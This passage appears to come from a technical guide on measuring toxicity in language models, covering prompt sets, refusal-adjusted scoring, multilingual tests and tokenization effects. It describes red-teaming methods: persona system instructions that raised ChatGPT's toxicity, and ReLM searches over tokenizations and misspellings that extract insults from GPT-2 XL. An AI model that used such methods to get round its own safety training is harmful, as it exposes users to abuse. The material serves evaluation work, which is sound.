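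These results give a practical reason to use more than one kind of prompt. After toxic openings, Gemma, Bloom and the base versions of Llama and Mistral all score between 95% and 100%, so the test barely separates them. After non-toxic openings, Bloom scores about half as high as the other three. Toxic openings are more useful for comparing the two instruction-tuned models, which differ by about 16 points after toxic openings but both score below 5% after non-toxic ones. Prompts are most useful for comparison when the models' scores are not close to 0% or 100%.

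The paper also looks for the words in a prompt that lead to toxic output. The researchers estimated how much each token contributed and found that nouns made up 25% of the most influential prompt tokens and verbs 14%, and that short, direct clauses were common. They suggest that filters should watch for nouns that name people or groups. The evidence for this is weak because they examined only outputs that scored at least 0.8 and give no matching counts for prompts that led to harmless text. Nouns are common in all English writing, so a share of 25% may mean little.

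Both sets of openings lean towards explicit toxicity, while ToxiGen covers the implicit kind. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* reports that 34% to 40% of responses to its prompts were toxic for four instruction-tuned models, three from Meta and one from Alibaba's Qwen series, which is high for models with safety training. Surana and colleagues tested DExperts, the method for making generated text less toxic, on both kinds of prompt. With DExperts, all of GPT-2's outputs counted as safe on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% did on ToxiGen. The real gap may be wider, since automatic scorers often miss implicit toxicity.

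### Direct requests and personas

Sentence openings suit a base model, but most people talk to instruction-tuned models by asking for things, so many testers have switched to requests. In *TrustGPT*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used requests for a different reason, to draw out more toxic content than the older prompt sets had. They cite an earlier test in which only 0.5% of ChatGPT's outputs on those sets scored above 0.5 for toxicity. They asked eight chat models directly for toxic, bad or harmful remarks about everyday situations.

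Refusals make the results of such tests hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues removed them before averaging. Suppose one model refuses 99 of 100 requests and answers the last with a text that scores 0.8 for toxicity, while another answers all 100 with texts that score 0.6. With refusals removed, the first model looks worse because its average is higher.

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, measured both parts. They asked ChatGPT, in its version of March 2023, to comment on more than 100 subjects such as countries, religions and professions. They varied the wording of the request and recorded how often the model answered, as well as how toxic the answers were. The last column below multiplies the two, which amounts to giving every refusal a score of zero:

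| Kind of remark requested | Toxicity of answers | Share answered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.13 | 99% | 0.13 |
| Any | 0.17 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Bad | 0.28 | 75% | 0.21 |
| Negative | 0.28 | 87% | 0.24 |
| Harmful | 0.30 | 53% | 0.16 |
| Toxic | 0.32 | 55% | 0.18 |

The product is only a rough guide, because the toxicity figures use the highest score among several answers, but it does change the ranking. Asking for toxic remarks produced the most offensive answers, but also so many refusals that the product was about the same as for a neutral request. Asking for merely negative remarks produced more toxicity overall. A test that uses only blunt requests for abuse can therefore understate how much toxic text a model will write in response to milder requests.

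The study focused on personas, using the system instruction to make ChatGPT speak as one of 90 characters: 69 historical figures, 12 people with common names from six countries, and nine characters with only a short description. Each character was given the requests and 2,000 openings to continue from RealToxicityPrompts, drawn equally from ten bands of toxicity. With no persona, the model's average toxicity was 0.11 on requests and 0.09 on openings. As "a good person" it scored 0.06 and 0.09, and as "a bad person" 0.62 and 0.42. With no persona it answered 13% of the requests for toxic remarks, compared with 96% as the bad person. Among the historical figures, dictators averaged 0.40 on requests and businesspeople 0.15.

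A persona can also make output less toxic. *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity* (2025) reports that instructing models to be highly agreeable reduced toxicity, while instructing them to be low in agreeableness increased it.

Results like these show what may happen if a company builds a product around a character or lets its customers write the system instruction, but not how often people who use the default settings will encounter abuse. A model that writes a cruel speech for a villain in a novel has done what the novelist asked, but the toxicity score doesn't take the request into account. The exact numbers come from a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, but the method is still useful because running the same prompts with and without a persona isolates the persona's effect.

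Kini and colleagues applied that method to 1,200 toxic openings, with system instructions that were neutral, forbade toxic text, or encouraged it. Encouragement raised the average toxicity of four of the five instruction-tuned models. Forbidding toxic text cut the toxic share of responses from 21% to 10% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but only from 45% to 38% for s1.1-14B, a version of the model with extra training on written-out reasoning. A test with a single neutral instruction would have shown that the reasoning model was more toxic, but not that it had become less responsive to an instruction to avoid toxic text.

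### What developers test

Developers' reports on new models now rarely include a separate toxicity score. Kini and colleagues list none for Qwen3, OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Several companies instead publish the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely.

In its report on Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic says the model responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that break its rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again reports high rates of harmless responses, and one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult requests taken from real use of its products and from people who had deliberately tried to provoke failures. It found the model safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

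Taking test prompts from real use is clearly better than using half-sentences from web pages, and counting needless refusals exposes a model that avoids toxic output by refusing everything. However, the headline rates combine offensive language with other dangers. If hateful requests make up 5% of such a test, and the rate of bad responses to them rises from 1% to 11%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point. Anthropic's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 was 0.29 points, so an elevenfold increase in bad responses to hateful requests could look like a small fluctuation.

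These tests are also close to their ceiling, as the direct requests in *TriEval* were, so they can barely separate the newest models.

### Other languages

Most prompt sets are in English, and so is much of the safety training. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a set of 425,000 prompts, with 25,000 in each of 17 languages. They followed the design of RealToxicityPrompts, with four equal bands of toxicity, but split whole documents instead of sentences. The prompts average about 400 tokens.

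Finding enough toxic text was difficult. One of the researchers' sources was a multilingual web collection whose makers had removed pages containing words from a list of obscenities. In nine of the languages, fewer than one in 10,000 of the remaining documents was toxic. They filled the gap with about 70,000 machine translations. The toxicity scores of the originals and the translations had a correlation of 0.725, which they take as a sign that a small amount of translation does little harm. But at that correlation, about half of the variation in one set of scores is unrelated to the other (0.725² ≈ 0.53), so many individual prompts must have become noticeably milder or harsher in translation.

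The team tested 62 models, generating ten outputs per prompt. Multilingual models' average toxicity scores were mostly somewhat higher in languages with less training text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, the average was 0.197 in the languages with the most text and 0.216 in those with the least. For the largest BLOOMZ model, it rose from 0.182 to 0.222. Hindi and Czech prompts led to the most toxic text, and Russian and Dutch prompts led to the least.

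Comparing toxicity scores across languages mixes the model's behavior with the scorer's. Jain and colleagues chose their 17 languages because Perspective API supports them, and they note evidence that it treats German differently from other languages. A gap of 0.02 between groups of languages could therefore come from the model or the scorer. Output length also confounds comparisons. The smallest BLOOMZ model had the lowest toxicity overall, but its answers averaged 96 characters, against 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Comparing two models within one language is safer than comparing one model across languages.

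### Do offensive prompts measure only imitation?

A sceptic can object that a base model's whole function is to continue text in keeping with the prompt, so if an abusive prompt produces abusive text, the score reflects the prompt more than the model.

There is good evidence that the toxicity of a prompt affects the toxicity of the continuation. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the two in base models. When Zhang and colleagues read a sample of highly toxic outputs, they judged every one to depend on its prompt. The continuation usually contained the same type of abuse as the prompt, such as obscenity, but the severity varied.

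But imitation explains only part of the toxicity in continuations, even for base models. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for about 42% of the variation, and continuations covered the full range of scores at every level of prompt toxicity. Models also differ in how much they imitate, as the drop in Llama's score after instruction tuning shows. For models with instruction tuning alone, the correlation was 0.44 overall, but 0.32 among mild prompts and 0.18 among highly toxic ones, so these models followed a mild tone more closely than an abusive one. The objection is therefore stronger for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, where a toxic prompt tests whether training has taught the model to stop imitating it.

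Users send offensive text when they lose their tempers, try to provoke the model, or paste in an abusive message to translate or report. This is the usual reason given for using offensive prompts, and it justifies testing such inputs, but it doesn't show that web text resembles them. Jain and colleagues compared their web-text prompts with translated messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the real messages elicited less toxic text. They suspect that safety training protects models better against what users write. A simpler explanation may be that they chose half of their own documents for high toxicity, while nobody selected the conversations that way.

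How much toxic inputs matter to a product depends on how common they are. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama produced toxic output for 62.8% of toxic inputs and 2.6% of other inputs. At those rates, if 1% of inputs are toxic, the overall rate is 3.2%, and about a fifth of the toxic output comes from toxic inputs. If 4% are toxic, they cause half of it. Below 4%, most of the toxic output would reach people who had written nothing offensive. A developer therefore needs more than the rate for toxic prompts to decide which group to worry about.

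### Assembling and documenting a prompt set

The steps below suit a company that wants to test a writing assistant, and most of them apply equally to a research comparison.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result. To estimate what users will see, take a random sample of what they type, with their permission and without personal details. To compare two base models, give both the same public openings. To learn how the assistant copes with abuse, collect abusive text on purpose.

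2. Build a separate group of prompts for each question, such as ordinary messages, toxic messages, prompts about minority groups without slurs, and requests that range from mildly negative to openly abusive. Run a small trial first. If every model scores near zero or near 100% on a group, add easier or harder prompts before using it for comparisons.

3. Score the prompts themselves, and record the scorer, the date and the cut-off. If you sample by toxicity band, state whether the bands apply to the whole text or only to the part the model sees. Record how common each band is in the source, so that readers can reweight the results.

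4. For every language, look first for text that people originally wrote in it. Label any translations, and ask native speakers to check a sample of the prompts and of the scores.

5. Fix everything around the prompt: the system instruction, the wording of the request, the chat format, the decoding settings and the maximum length. Publish all of it. To measure the effect of a persona or a safety instruction, run the same prompts with and without it.

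6. Keep some prompts private and write new ones for each round, since a published set can end up in a model's training data. In a revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company specified which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training. Toxicity tests would benefit from the same detail.

7. Report each group separately, with the number of prompts, the number of outputs per prompt and the share of refusals. Give the toxicity of all responses, with refusals included, next to the toxicity of the answers alone. If you also need a single overall figure, publish the weight of each group and the usage data behind it.

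## Varying the tokens and the spelling while keeping the words

A tester can present a fixed set of prompts in different forms, either by splitting the same characters into different tokens or by changing a few characters, as a typo does. These two changes have different effects, though researchers sometimes group both as noise. Most people who use a language model can misspell a word but can't choose its tokens.

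### One short word, split and misspelled

GPT-2's vocabulary has a token for the word "the". It also has tokens for "th", for "he" and for each single letter, so four token sequences spell the word:

| Token sequence | Number of tokens |
|---|---|
| the (canonical) | 1 |
| th + e | 2 |
| t + he | 2 |
| t + h + e | 3 |

A model can receive different token numbers for text that looks the same to a reader. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists "the" as token 1169, and its pieces "th" and "e" as tokens 400 and 68.

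A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the word. That is 4 for a three-letter word and 1,024 for an eleven-letter one. The true number is often lower, because a split counts only if every piece is in the vocabulary. "Hello, world" has 12 characters, including the comma and the space, so it has at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 splits. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 under GPT-2's tokenizer, while the other Vieira paper mentions hundreds.

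Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, calculated how many ways whole sentences in seven South Asian languages can be split into tokens. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, a typical sentence had between 10⁵⁴ and 10⁷² possible splits, depending on the language.

The canonical split isn't always the one a person would guess. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary. The canonical split isn't always the shortest either. The reliable way to check whether a split is canonical is to turn its tokens back into text, run the tokenizer on that text, and see whether the same tokens come out.

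Changing the spelling produces a different set of variants. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, also known as edit distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. With an alphabet of 26 lower-case letters, "the" has 179 neighbours at a distance of one:

| Edit | Number of strings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a letter | 3 | he, te, th |
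| Replace a letter | 3 × 25 = 75 | she, tie, thx |
| Insert a letter | 4 × 26 − 3 = 101 | then, they, tthe |

The insertion row subtracts three because doubling a letter gives the same string whether the new copy goes before or after the original. With all 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, the total rises to 662.

The number of one-edit neighbours grows steadily with a word's length, while the maximum number of ways to split the word into tokens doubles with each added letter. A 20-letter word with no doubled letters has 1,046 lower-case neighbours and up to 524,288 splits.

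Many of the 179 neighbours are different words, such as "she", "they" and "tie", rather than misspellings, so a tester who picks edits at random will often change what a prompt means. One edit turns "duck" into a swear word. The very common typo "teh" counts as two edits, so a one-edit test misses it. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, use a more realistic rule, which either doubles a letter or replaces it with one next to it on the keyboard.

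A misspelling usually changes a word's tokens too. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "the" into one token but "thx" into two, "th" and "x". If a model responds differently to "thx", the cause could be the new letter or the split into two tokens. A third version, "the" split into "th" and "e", separates these causes because it differs from "the" only in its tokens and from "thx" only in its last letter.

### The probability of a string

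The usual calculation multiplies token probabilities along the canonical split. But people read characters, and a slur on the screen is equally offensive whichever tokens the model used to write it. The true probability of a string s is therefore a sum over every token sequence t that spells it:

p(s) = Σ p(t), over all t that spell s

Here is an invented example for the chance that a model writes "the" next, leaving aside longer words such as "then":

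| Token sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| th + e | 0.002 × 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| t + he | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| t + h + e | 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| Total | | 0.040252 |

The canonical split supplies 99.4% of the total here, so ignoring the others does little harm.

The sum is hard to compute for longer text because a token's probability depends on the exact tokens before it. The chance of "e" after "th" differs from its chance after "t" and "h", so each split needs a separate calculation, and a sentence can have too many splits for any computer to go through. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues approximate the sum by reading the string one character at a time and keeping only the K most probable partial splits. Raising K above about 8 brought little improvement. Raising K also slowed the computation, from 36 bytes of text per second at K = 2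 to 3 at K = 128 with Llama 3.1 8B.

A top-k cut-off reduces the number of terms in the sum. In an example from Kuchnik and colleagues, a cut-off of k = 2 rules out two of the four ways to tokenize "The".

The canonical split leaves out more of the probability for some texts than for others. It holds nearly all of the probability of "Hello, world", but the gap was much larger on a sample of Wikipedia articles. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a text's probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.66 bits per byte when they counted only canonical splits and 0.53 when they added the others. Over 100 bytes, this difference adds up to 13 bits, so the summed probability is about 8,000 times the canonical one. That is an average, and a few awkward stretches of text may account for most of it. Counting only canonical splits gives a lower limit on a string's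 probability, and the full probability is sometimes much higher.

Models also generate non-canonical sequences. A model can't replace tokens it has already generated, so if it generates "th" and then "e" instead of the single token "the", the result is non-canonical. Kuchnik and colleagues found that this affected about 3% of unprompted samples from GPT-2 and 2% from the larger GPT-2 XL.

Those percentages probably don't hold for long outputs. Vieira, Liu and colleagues calculated how much better six models would predict text if they could produce only canonical sequences. The gain in bits equals −log₂ Z, where Z is the share of a model's complete outputs that are canonical throughout. The smallest GPT-2 gained 1.9 bits, so Z = 2⁻¹·⁹, or about 27%. Across the six models, Z ranges from about 25% to 57%.

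Output length could explain why the figures of 27% canonical and 3% non-canonical are compatible. A single non-canonical split makes the whole output non-canonical, and the GPT-2 outputs in this test could run to 1,024 tokens. If they were all that long, Z = 27% would mean about one non-canonical split per 780 tokens. At that rate, about 3% of 24-token samples would contain one. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers' quick check for canonical sequences is occasionally wrong.

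A tester who saves only the text and tokenizes it again later will sometimes calculate the probability of a token sequence that the model never wrote. Saving the tokens along with the text avoids this error.

### How well models read unusual tokens

A model's training text normally contains only canonical sequences, so one might expect any other split to look like nonsense to it. *Broken Tokens?* tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 20 benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, reading and mathematics. The researchers left the text of every question alone. They changed only its tokens, either by picking at random among the splits finer than the canonical one or by cutting everything into single characters. This is the average share of its normal score that each model kept:

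| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's result is impressive, given that it had never seen such input in training. However, the percentages of the score retained overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On one set of school science questions, OLMo-2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. It kept 51% of its score, but guessing among the four options would earn about 25%, so OLMo-2 kept only 28% of its lead over guessing.

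Unusual tokens can even improve a model's accuracy. Llama's rose from 36.5% to 70.2% on ten-digit sums when the researchers grouped the digits in threes from the right, as people do, instead of from the left.

The base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama responded differently to requests in single characters. At best, 32% of the words in their replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. The replies were full of doubled and substituted letters, such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although some were recognisably on topic.

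The paper's explanation is that models understand these words but treat them as misspellings. Both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama could repeat an oddly split word correctly more than 90% of the time. The researchers then showed them a misspelled word with canonical tokens and a correctly spelled word with unusual ones, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48% of the time and the tuned one 56%, both close to chance. A base model continues in the style of its prompt, so it imitates the apparent errors. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in clean prose even when the prompt is badly written.

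An experiment with a small Llama model supports this account. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in its replies to single-character requests were common English words. When the researchers repeated the training without the markers that separate a request from its answer, the share was 7%. Jain, Day and Can, who tested programming tasks, also found that instruction tuning made the biggest difference. They followed OLMo-2 7B through its training and found that the internal effect of odd splits shrank in most layers but never disappeared.

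The effect of unusual splits also depends on the task. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model questions split in unusual ways. Its accuracy fell by 11.5 points on puzzles about the letters inside words, but by 1.2 to 5.2 points on six tests of a more ordinary kind. A one-billion-parameter Llama, trained on the letter puzzles with canonical tokens, lost 29.8% of its accuracy when the splits were random. Training on varied splits largely prevented such losses. Safety training can also be less effective on text with unusual tokenizations.

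### When confusion looks like safety

Suppose a tester gives a base model 1,000 prompts with their usual tokens, then repeats the test with unusual ones. These figures are invented:

| | Usual tokens | Unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Readable outputs | 1,000 | 300 |
| Toxic outputs | 100 | 45 |
| Toxic fraction | 10% | 4.5% |
| Toxic share of readable outputs | 10% | 15% |

The toxic fraction has fallen by more than half because most of the outputs are now gibberish, which rarely scores as toxic. Among the readable outputs, toxic text has become more common, so the drop does not show that unusual tokens make the model safer.

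Dividing by readable outputs doesn't completely fix the comparison. The 300 prompts that still led to readable text may be the shortest or simplest, and they may have been more provocative to begin with. It's better to compare the toxic share on only the prompts that led to readable text in both versions. Gibberish may also contain insults too garbled for a scorer to recognise, so a person should read a sample of it.

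The tester also needs to check whether the model still understands its input, for example by splitting harmless questions with known answers the same way. If accuracy on those questions drops sharply, a low toxicity score on the altered prompts is very weak evidence of safety.

The check only works if the model can do the task. Ghosh and Jyothi gave the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 a multiple-choice knowledge test, and it scored 26% with its usual tokens. With random splits, its score rose by about a quarter. The model had often failed to reply with a letter as instructed, so the scores were close to arbitrary and the increase was not evidence of improvement.

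### Other languages

Most of this evidence concerns English, which tokenizers handle unusually well. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi published a study of 27 languages and six tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and school mathematics. They report the share of its normal score that each model lost, averaged over languages and tasks:

| Model | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
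|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 21% |

In *Broken Tokens?*, the same Llama model lost about 12% with random splits in English. The tests differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a loss twice as large suggests that English was a favourable case.

Accuracy fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. Unusual splits usually make a text longer in tokens, and the added length alone might lower accuracy. To test this, the researchers repeated the science questions using only splits with nearly as many tokens as the canonical one, or slightly more. They conclude that most of the loss remained, but the results are uneven. When the new splits were up to 5% longer, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 77.3% to 74.2% in Croatian. In English it barely changed, from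 88.0% to 87.9%, and in French it rose slightly.

A model can also appear robust because its tokenizer allows few alternative splits. Qwen's tokenizer cuts Gujarati nearly into single characters, so a typical sentence has only about 13 possible splits, compared with about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's tokenizer. On the science questions in Gujarati, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2, but Qwen's smaller loss is poor evidence that it processes Gujarati more flexibly. The researchers left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason.

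As a remedy, Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B further on English science questions, each split in up to 30 different ways. This mainly made the model better at the questions. Accuracy with random splits, averaged over all the languages, rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, which they describe as better robustness. Accuracy with canonical tokens also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6%. Training on the same questions repeated 30 times with canonical tokens brought much of the same improvement.

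These differences complicate comparisons of toxicity between languages. If changing the tokens sharply lowers a model's toxic fraction in Hungarian but barely lowers it in English, the most likely reason is that the model processes the altered Hungarian less accurately.

### Misspelled prompts

Misspellings matter more than unusual tokens for most products because people make them often. But direct measurements of how misspelled prompts change the toxicity of freely generated text are hard to find. The nearest result is from an extraction test by Kuchnik and colleagues, who extracted insults from 2.5 times as many prompts when they allowed one-character edits and non-canonical tokens. They allowed both at once, so we can't tell how much the edits alone contributed.

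Misspelling a prompt could make a base model's output more or less toxic. Careless spelling may be more common in the rougher parts of the web, in which case the model would tend to follow a misspelled prompt with ruder text. But a misspelled insult may influence the model less than a correctly spelled one. Neither argument should carry much weight without measurements.

The evidence is better on how typing errors affect a model's general competence. Jain, Day and Can made many versions of the prompts for 164 programming tasks, some with typing errors in the task description and others split into tokens in unusual ways. An instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model wrote one program for each version, always choosing the most probable token. For comparison, it also wrote programs from the unaltered prompts with ordinary random sampling. It failed least often with the unaltered prompts, more often with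 the typing errors, and most often with the unusual splits.

The researchers suggest that typing errors lead the model to more varied attempts because they alter the text itself. A simpler explanation is that the errors did less damage, since each one changed a single letter in a token, while the splitting procedure could break a token into many pieces. Because the changes differed in strength, the experiment can't show whether letters or token boundaries matter more. A fair comparison would match the number of tokens, as in "th" + "e" and "th" + "x".

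Adding a space to the end of a prompt, a change readers can't see, can greatly alter a model's output. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned the next word, "one", a probability of 0.98. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability fell to 0.0000005 and the model wrote something else. GPT-2's tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so " one" is a single token. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model must continue with "one" without the space, a separate token that rarely appeared in that position in its training data.

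Prompts that stop in the middle of a word cause a similar problem. After "Hello, worl", GPT-2's most probable next token produced "worlwide". Some software addresses this by removing the prompt's last token and having the model generate it again. This fixes the proverb prompt but not "worl", which takes up two tokens. A team that builds prompts by cutting sentences in half should cut between words and remove any space at the end. Otherwise a stray space could change a toxicity score more than the prompt's content does.

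Testing many variants of a prompt also gives the model more chances to write something toxic. If every output has a 5% chance of being toxic, at least one of 20 will be toxic 64% of the time, even if the spelling makes no difference. The proper comparison for 20 misspelled versions is therefore 20 outputs from the original prompt. Jain, Day and Can score their programs with a formula that suits this comparison. The same formula converts a toxicity probability for 25 outputs into one for five.

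A basic experiment on misspelled prompts could go like this:

1. Choose the kinds of error in advance, such as neighbouring keys, doubled letters and swapped letters. If possible, copy the kinds and rates of error found in real messages.
2. Make several misspelled versions of every prompt. Have a person check a sample to see whether the intended words are still clear, and remove versions that have become different words.
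3. Score the altered prompts for toxicity again, since an edit can create or destroy an offensive word. Check some of these scores by hand, because misspellings also affect scorers.
4. For each misspelled version, prepare a correctly spelled one with the same number of tokens, if the model accepts tokens directly.
5. Collect equal numbers of outputs for every version with the same decoding settings, and compare the results prompt by prompt.

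### Who can change the tokens

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own computer and give it any token sequence. Someone typing into a chatbot normally can't choose the tokens, because the chat service receives characters and its tokenizer turns them into the canonical sequence. Programming interfaces vary in whether they accept token numbers as well as text, so a tester should check.

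Unusual splits can also arise by accident. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a finished model's vocabulary to reduce computation, or replace the tokenizer to suit another language. The same sentence can then reach the model in pieces it never saw in training. Software that tokenizes two texts separately and joins the results can have a similar effect if the join falls where the tokenizer would have merged two tokens.

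Whether to include either kind of variation depends on the purpose of the test:

| Purpose | Unusual tokens | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate what users of a hosted chatbot will see | Leave out, unless the interface accepts tokens | Include at the rate users make them |
| Assess a model before publishing its weights | Include | Include |
| Check a model after changing its tokenizer | Compare the old and new splits of the same prompts | Optional |
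| Calculate the probability of a particular string | Sum over the likeliest splits | Include only if variants count as the same string |

A tester who includes unusual tokens should report how many extra cuts each text received, because "random" splitting can mean very different amounts of cutting. If every piece of a word is in the vocabulary, choosing evenly among all its splits changes the word severely, cutting half the gaps between letters on average, or about five in an eleven-letter word. *Broken Tokens?* found that performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller, so results from light and heavy splitting should be averaged separately. Steger and colleagues found that StochasTok, a published sampling method, favours some splits over others and can never produce certain ones, so a test that relies on it could miss the splits to which a model responds worst.

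## Extracting offensive text with pattern queries

A tester who tries variations in tokens and spelling one at a time might miss the one that matters. Kuchnik and colleagues built ReLM, a program that searches all the variations together. The tester writes a pattern describing a set of strings, and ReLM lists those the model can produce, starting with the most probable.

In a talk about ReLM, Kuchnik and colleagues gave the example of an email assistant running on GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The user mentions a software bug and types "What". Under top-40 decoding, the model may continue with "is the problem?" or with a swear word. The swear word was five times as likely in an email to Brittney as in one to Michael. Someone who tries the assistant a few times may see only the polite continuation.

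### Testing every date at once

Most tests of a model's knowledge either offer a few fixed answers or let the model write freely. Kuchnik and colleagues show the drawbacks of both, using George Washington's date of birth as an example. With fixed answers, the question's difficulty depends on the wrong dates offered. A model that knows only the year will pick the right date if no other option has that year. When allowed to write freely, GPT-2 XL produced "this day in 1732" and "a farm", which are hard to score.

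A pattern for "month, day, year" covers every possible date and nothing else. Among all possible dates for George Washington's birth, GPT-2 XL ranked July 4, 1732 first and had the correct date, February 22, 1732, in its top ten. A pattern can cover insults in the same way, so the tester doesn't have to guess which few to try or read through thousands of outputs that contain none.

### From a pattern to a list of strings

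ReLM's patterns are regular expressions, which are short formulas for sets of strings. A vertical bar means "or", so "The (cat|dog)" describes two strings, "The cat" and "The dog". An asterisk means the item before it can occur any number of times, including zero.

ReLM first turns the expression into a graph of points joined by arrows, with one character on each arrow. In this example, the arrows spell "The" and a space, then branch into "cat" and "dog". Every route from the start to the end spells a string that matches the expression.

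If the tester wants to allow for misspellings, ReLM then adds every string within one edit of a match. One way to picture this is to add a second copy of the graph, with an arrow from the first copy to the second for each possible edit. The second copy has no edit arrows, so no route can contain more than one edit. Using the 95 printable keyboard characters, 1,418 strings are one edit away from "The cat" and another 1,418 are one edit away from "The dog". With the two originals, the pattern now covers 2,838 strings, but the graph has only about doubled in size. Repeating the step allows two edits.

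ReLM next converts the graph from characters to tokens, because the model works with tokens. It checks each token in the model's vocabulary against every point in the graph. Wherever the token's characters match a route, ReLM adds a shortcut arrow from the start of that route to its end. For example, the token "The" becomes a single arrow that bypasses the separate arrows for T, h and e. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of points, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the longest token.

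The shortcuts have to be built from the whole graph, because a token can span two parts of a pattern. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) gives the example of a pattern that matches one or more repeats of "foo" followed by "d". The token "food" covers both the last repeat and the "d", so a program that converted each part separately would miss it.

The finished graph contains every tokenization of every matching string, and keeping only the canonical ones takes more work. For a small pattern, a tester can list all the strings and run the tokenizer on each. For a larger one, ReLM can discard non-canonical paths during the search, or apply the tokenizer's merges to the graph in order. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) gives an efficient way to build a graph of canonical tokenizations for byte-pair encoding.

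ReLM runs the language model only at this point. At each step, top-40 decoding leaves at most 40 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Removing a token also removes every string that would have continued from it, so one calculation can eliminate thousands of candidates.

ReLM searches what remains with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. It defines the length of a step as the negative logarithm of the token's probability:

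cost of a path = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path is the most probable token sequence. Here is an invented example in which the tester supplies "The" as a prompt. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the rescaling that top-40 decoding applies:

| Token path after "The" | Calculation | Probability | Cost |
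|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| dog | 0.008 | 0.008 | 4.8 |
| c + at | 0.002 × 0.05 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| d + og | 0.001 × 0.04 | 0.00004 | 10.1 |

The search always extends the most probable path so far. Adding a token can never make a path more probable, so once the most probable path is a complete match, no unfinished path can lead to a better one. ReLM would return "cat", "dog", "cat" and "dog", in that order, with repeats because it treats two tokenizations of the same text as separate matches. If "d" ranked 41st after "The", the last row would disappear.

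The cut-off doesn't apply to text that the tester supplies as a prompt, since the model doesn't have to generate it. A query can include many prompts, and ReLM starts with those to which the model assigns the highest probability. This order produces the first results within tens of seconds, whereas visiting every prompt first could take far longer. But if the tester stops early, the prompts already covered may not be typical of the rest.

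### The insult test

Kuchnik and colleagues tested only explicit toxicity, because a pattern can match listed insults but not sarcasm or veiled stereotypes. They searched one 41-gigabyte file of The Pile, a large public collection of training text, for six strong insults. An ordinary text search found 2,807 matching passages within seconds. They then ran two tests on GPT-2 XL with top-40 decoding.

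In the prompted test, the researchers cut each passage just before the insult and gave the model the first part. A passage counted as a success if ReLM extracted at least one match. In the unprompted test, the model had to produce the whole passage without a prompt, and they also counted how many token sequences ReLM extracted, up to 1,000 per passage.

For each test, they compared a baseline of canonical tokens and exact spelling with a wider search that allowed every tokenization and one edit. The wider search was slow in the prompted test and reached only a little over 150 passages in five hours. The table shows the share of passages that led to at least one extraction:

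| Test | Passages | Baseline | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Just over 150 | 27% | 91% |
| Prompted | 2,807 | 37% | Not reported |
| Unprompted | Just over 150 | Not reported | 18% |
| Unprompted | 2,807 | About 2.5% (inferred below) | 8% |

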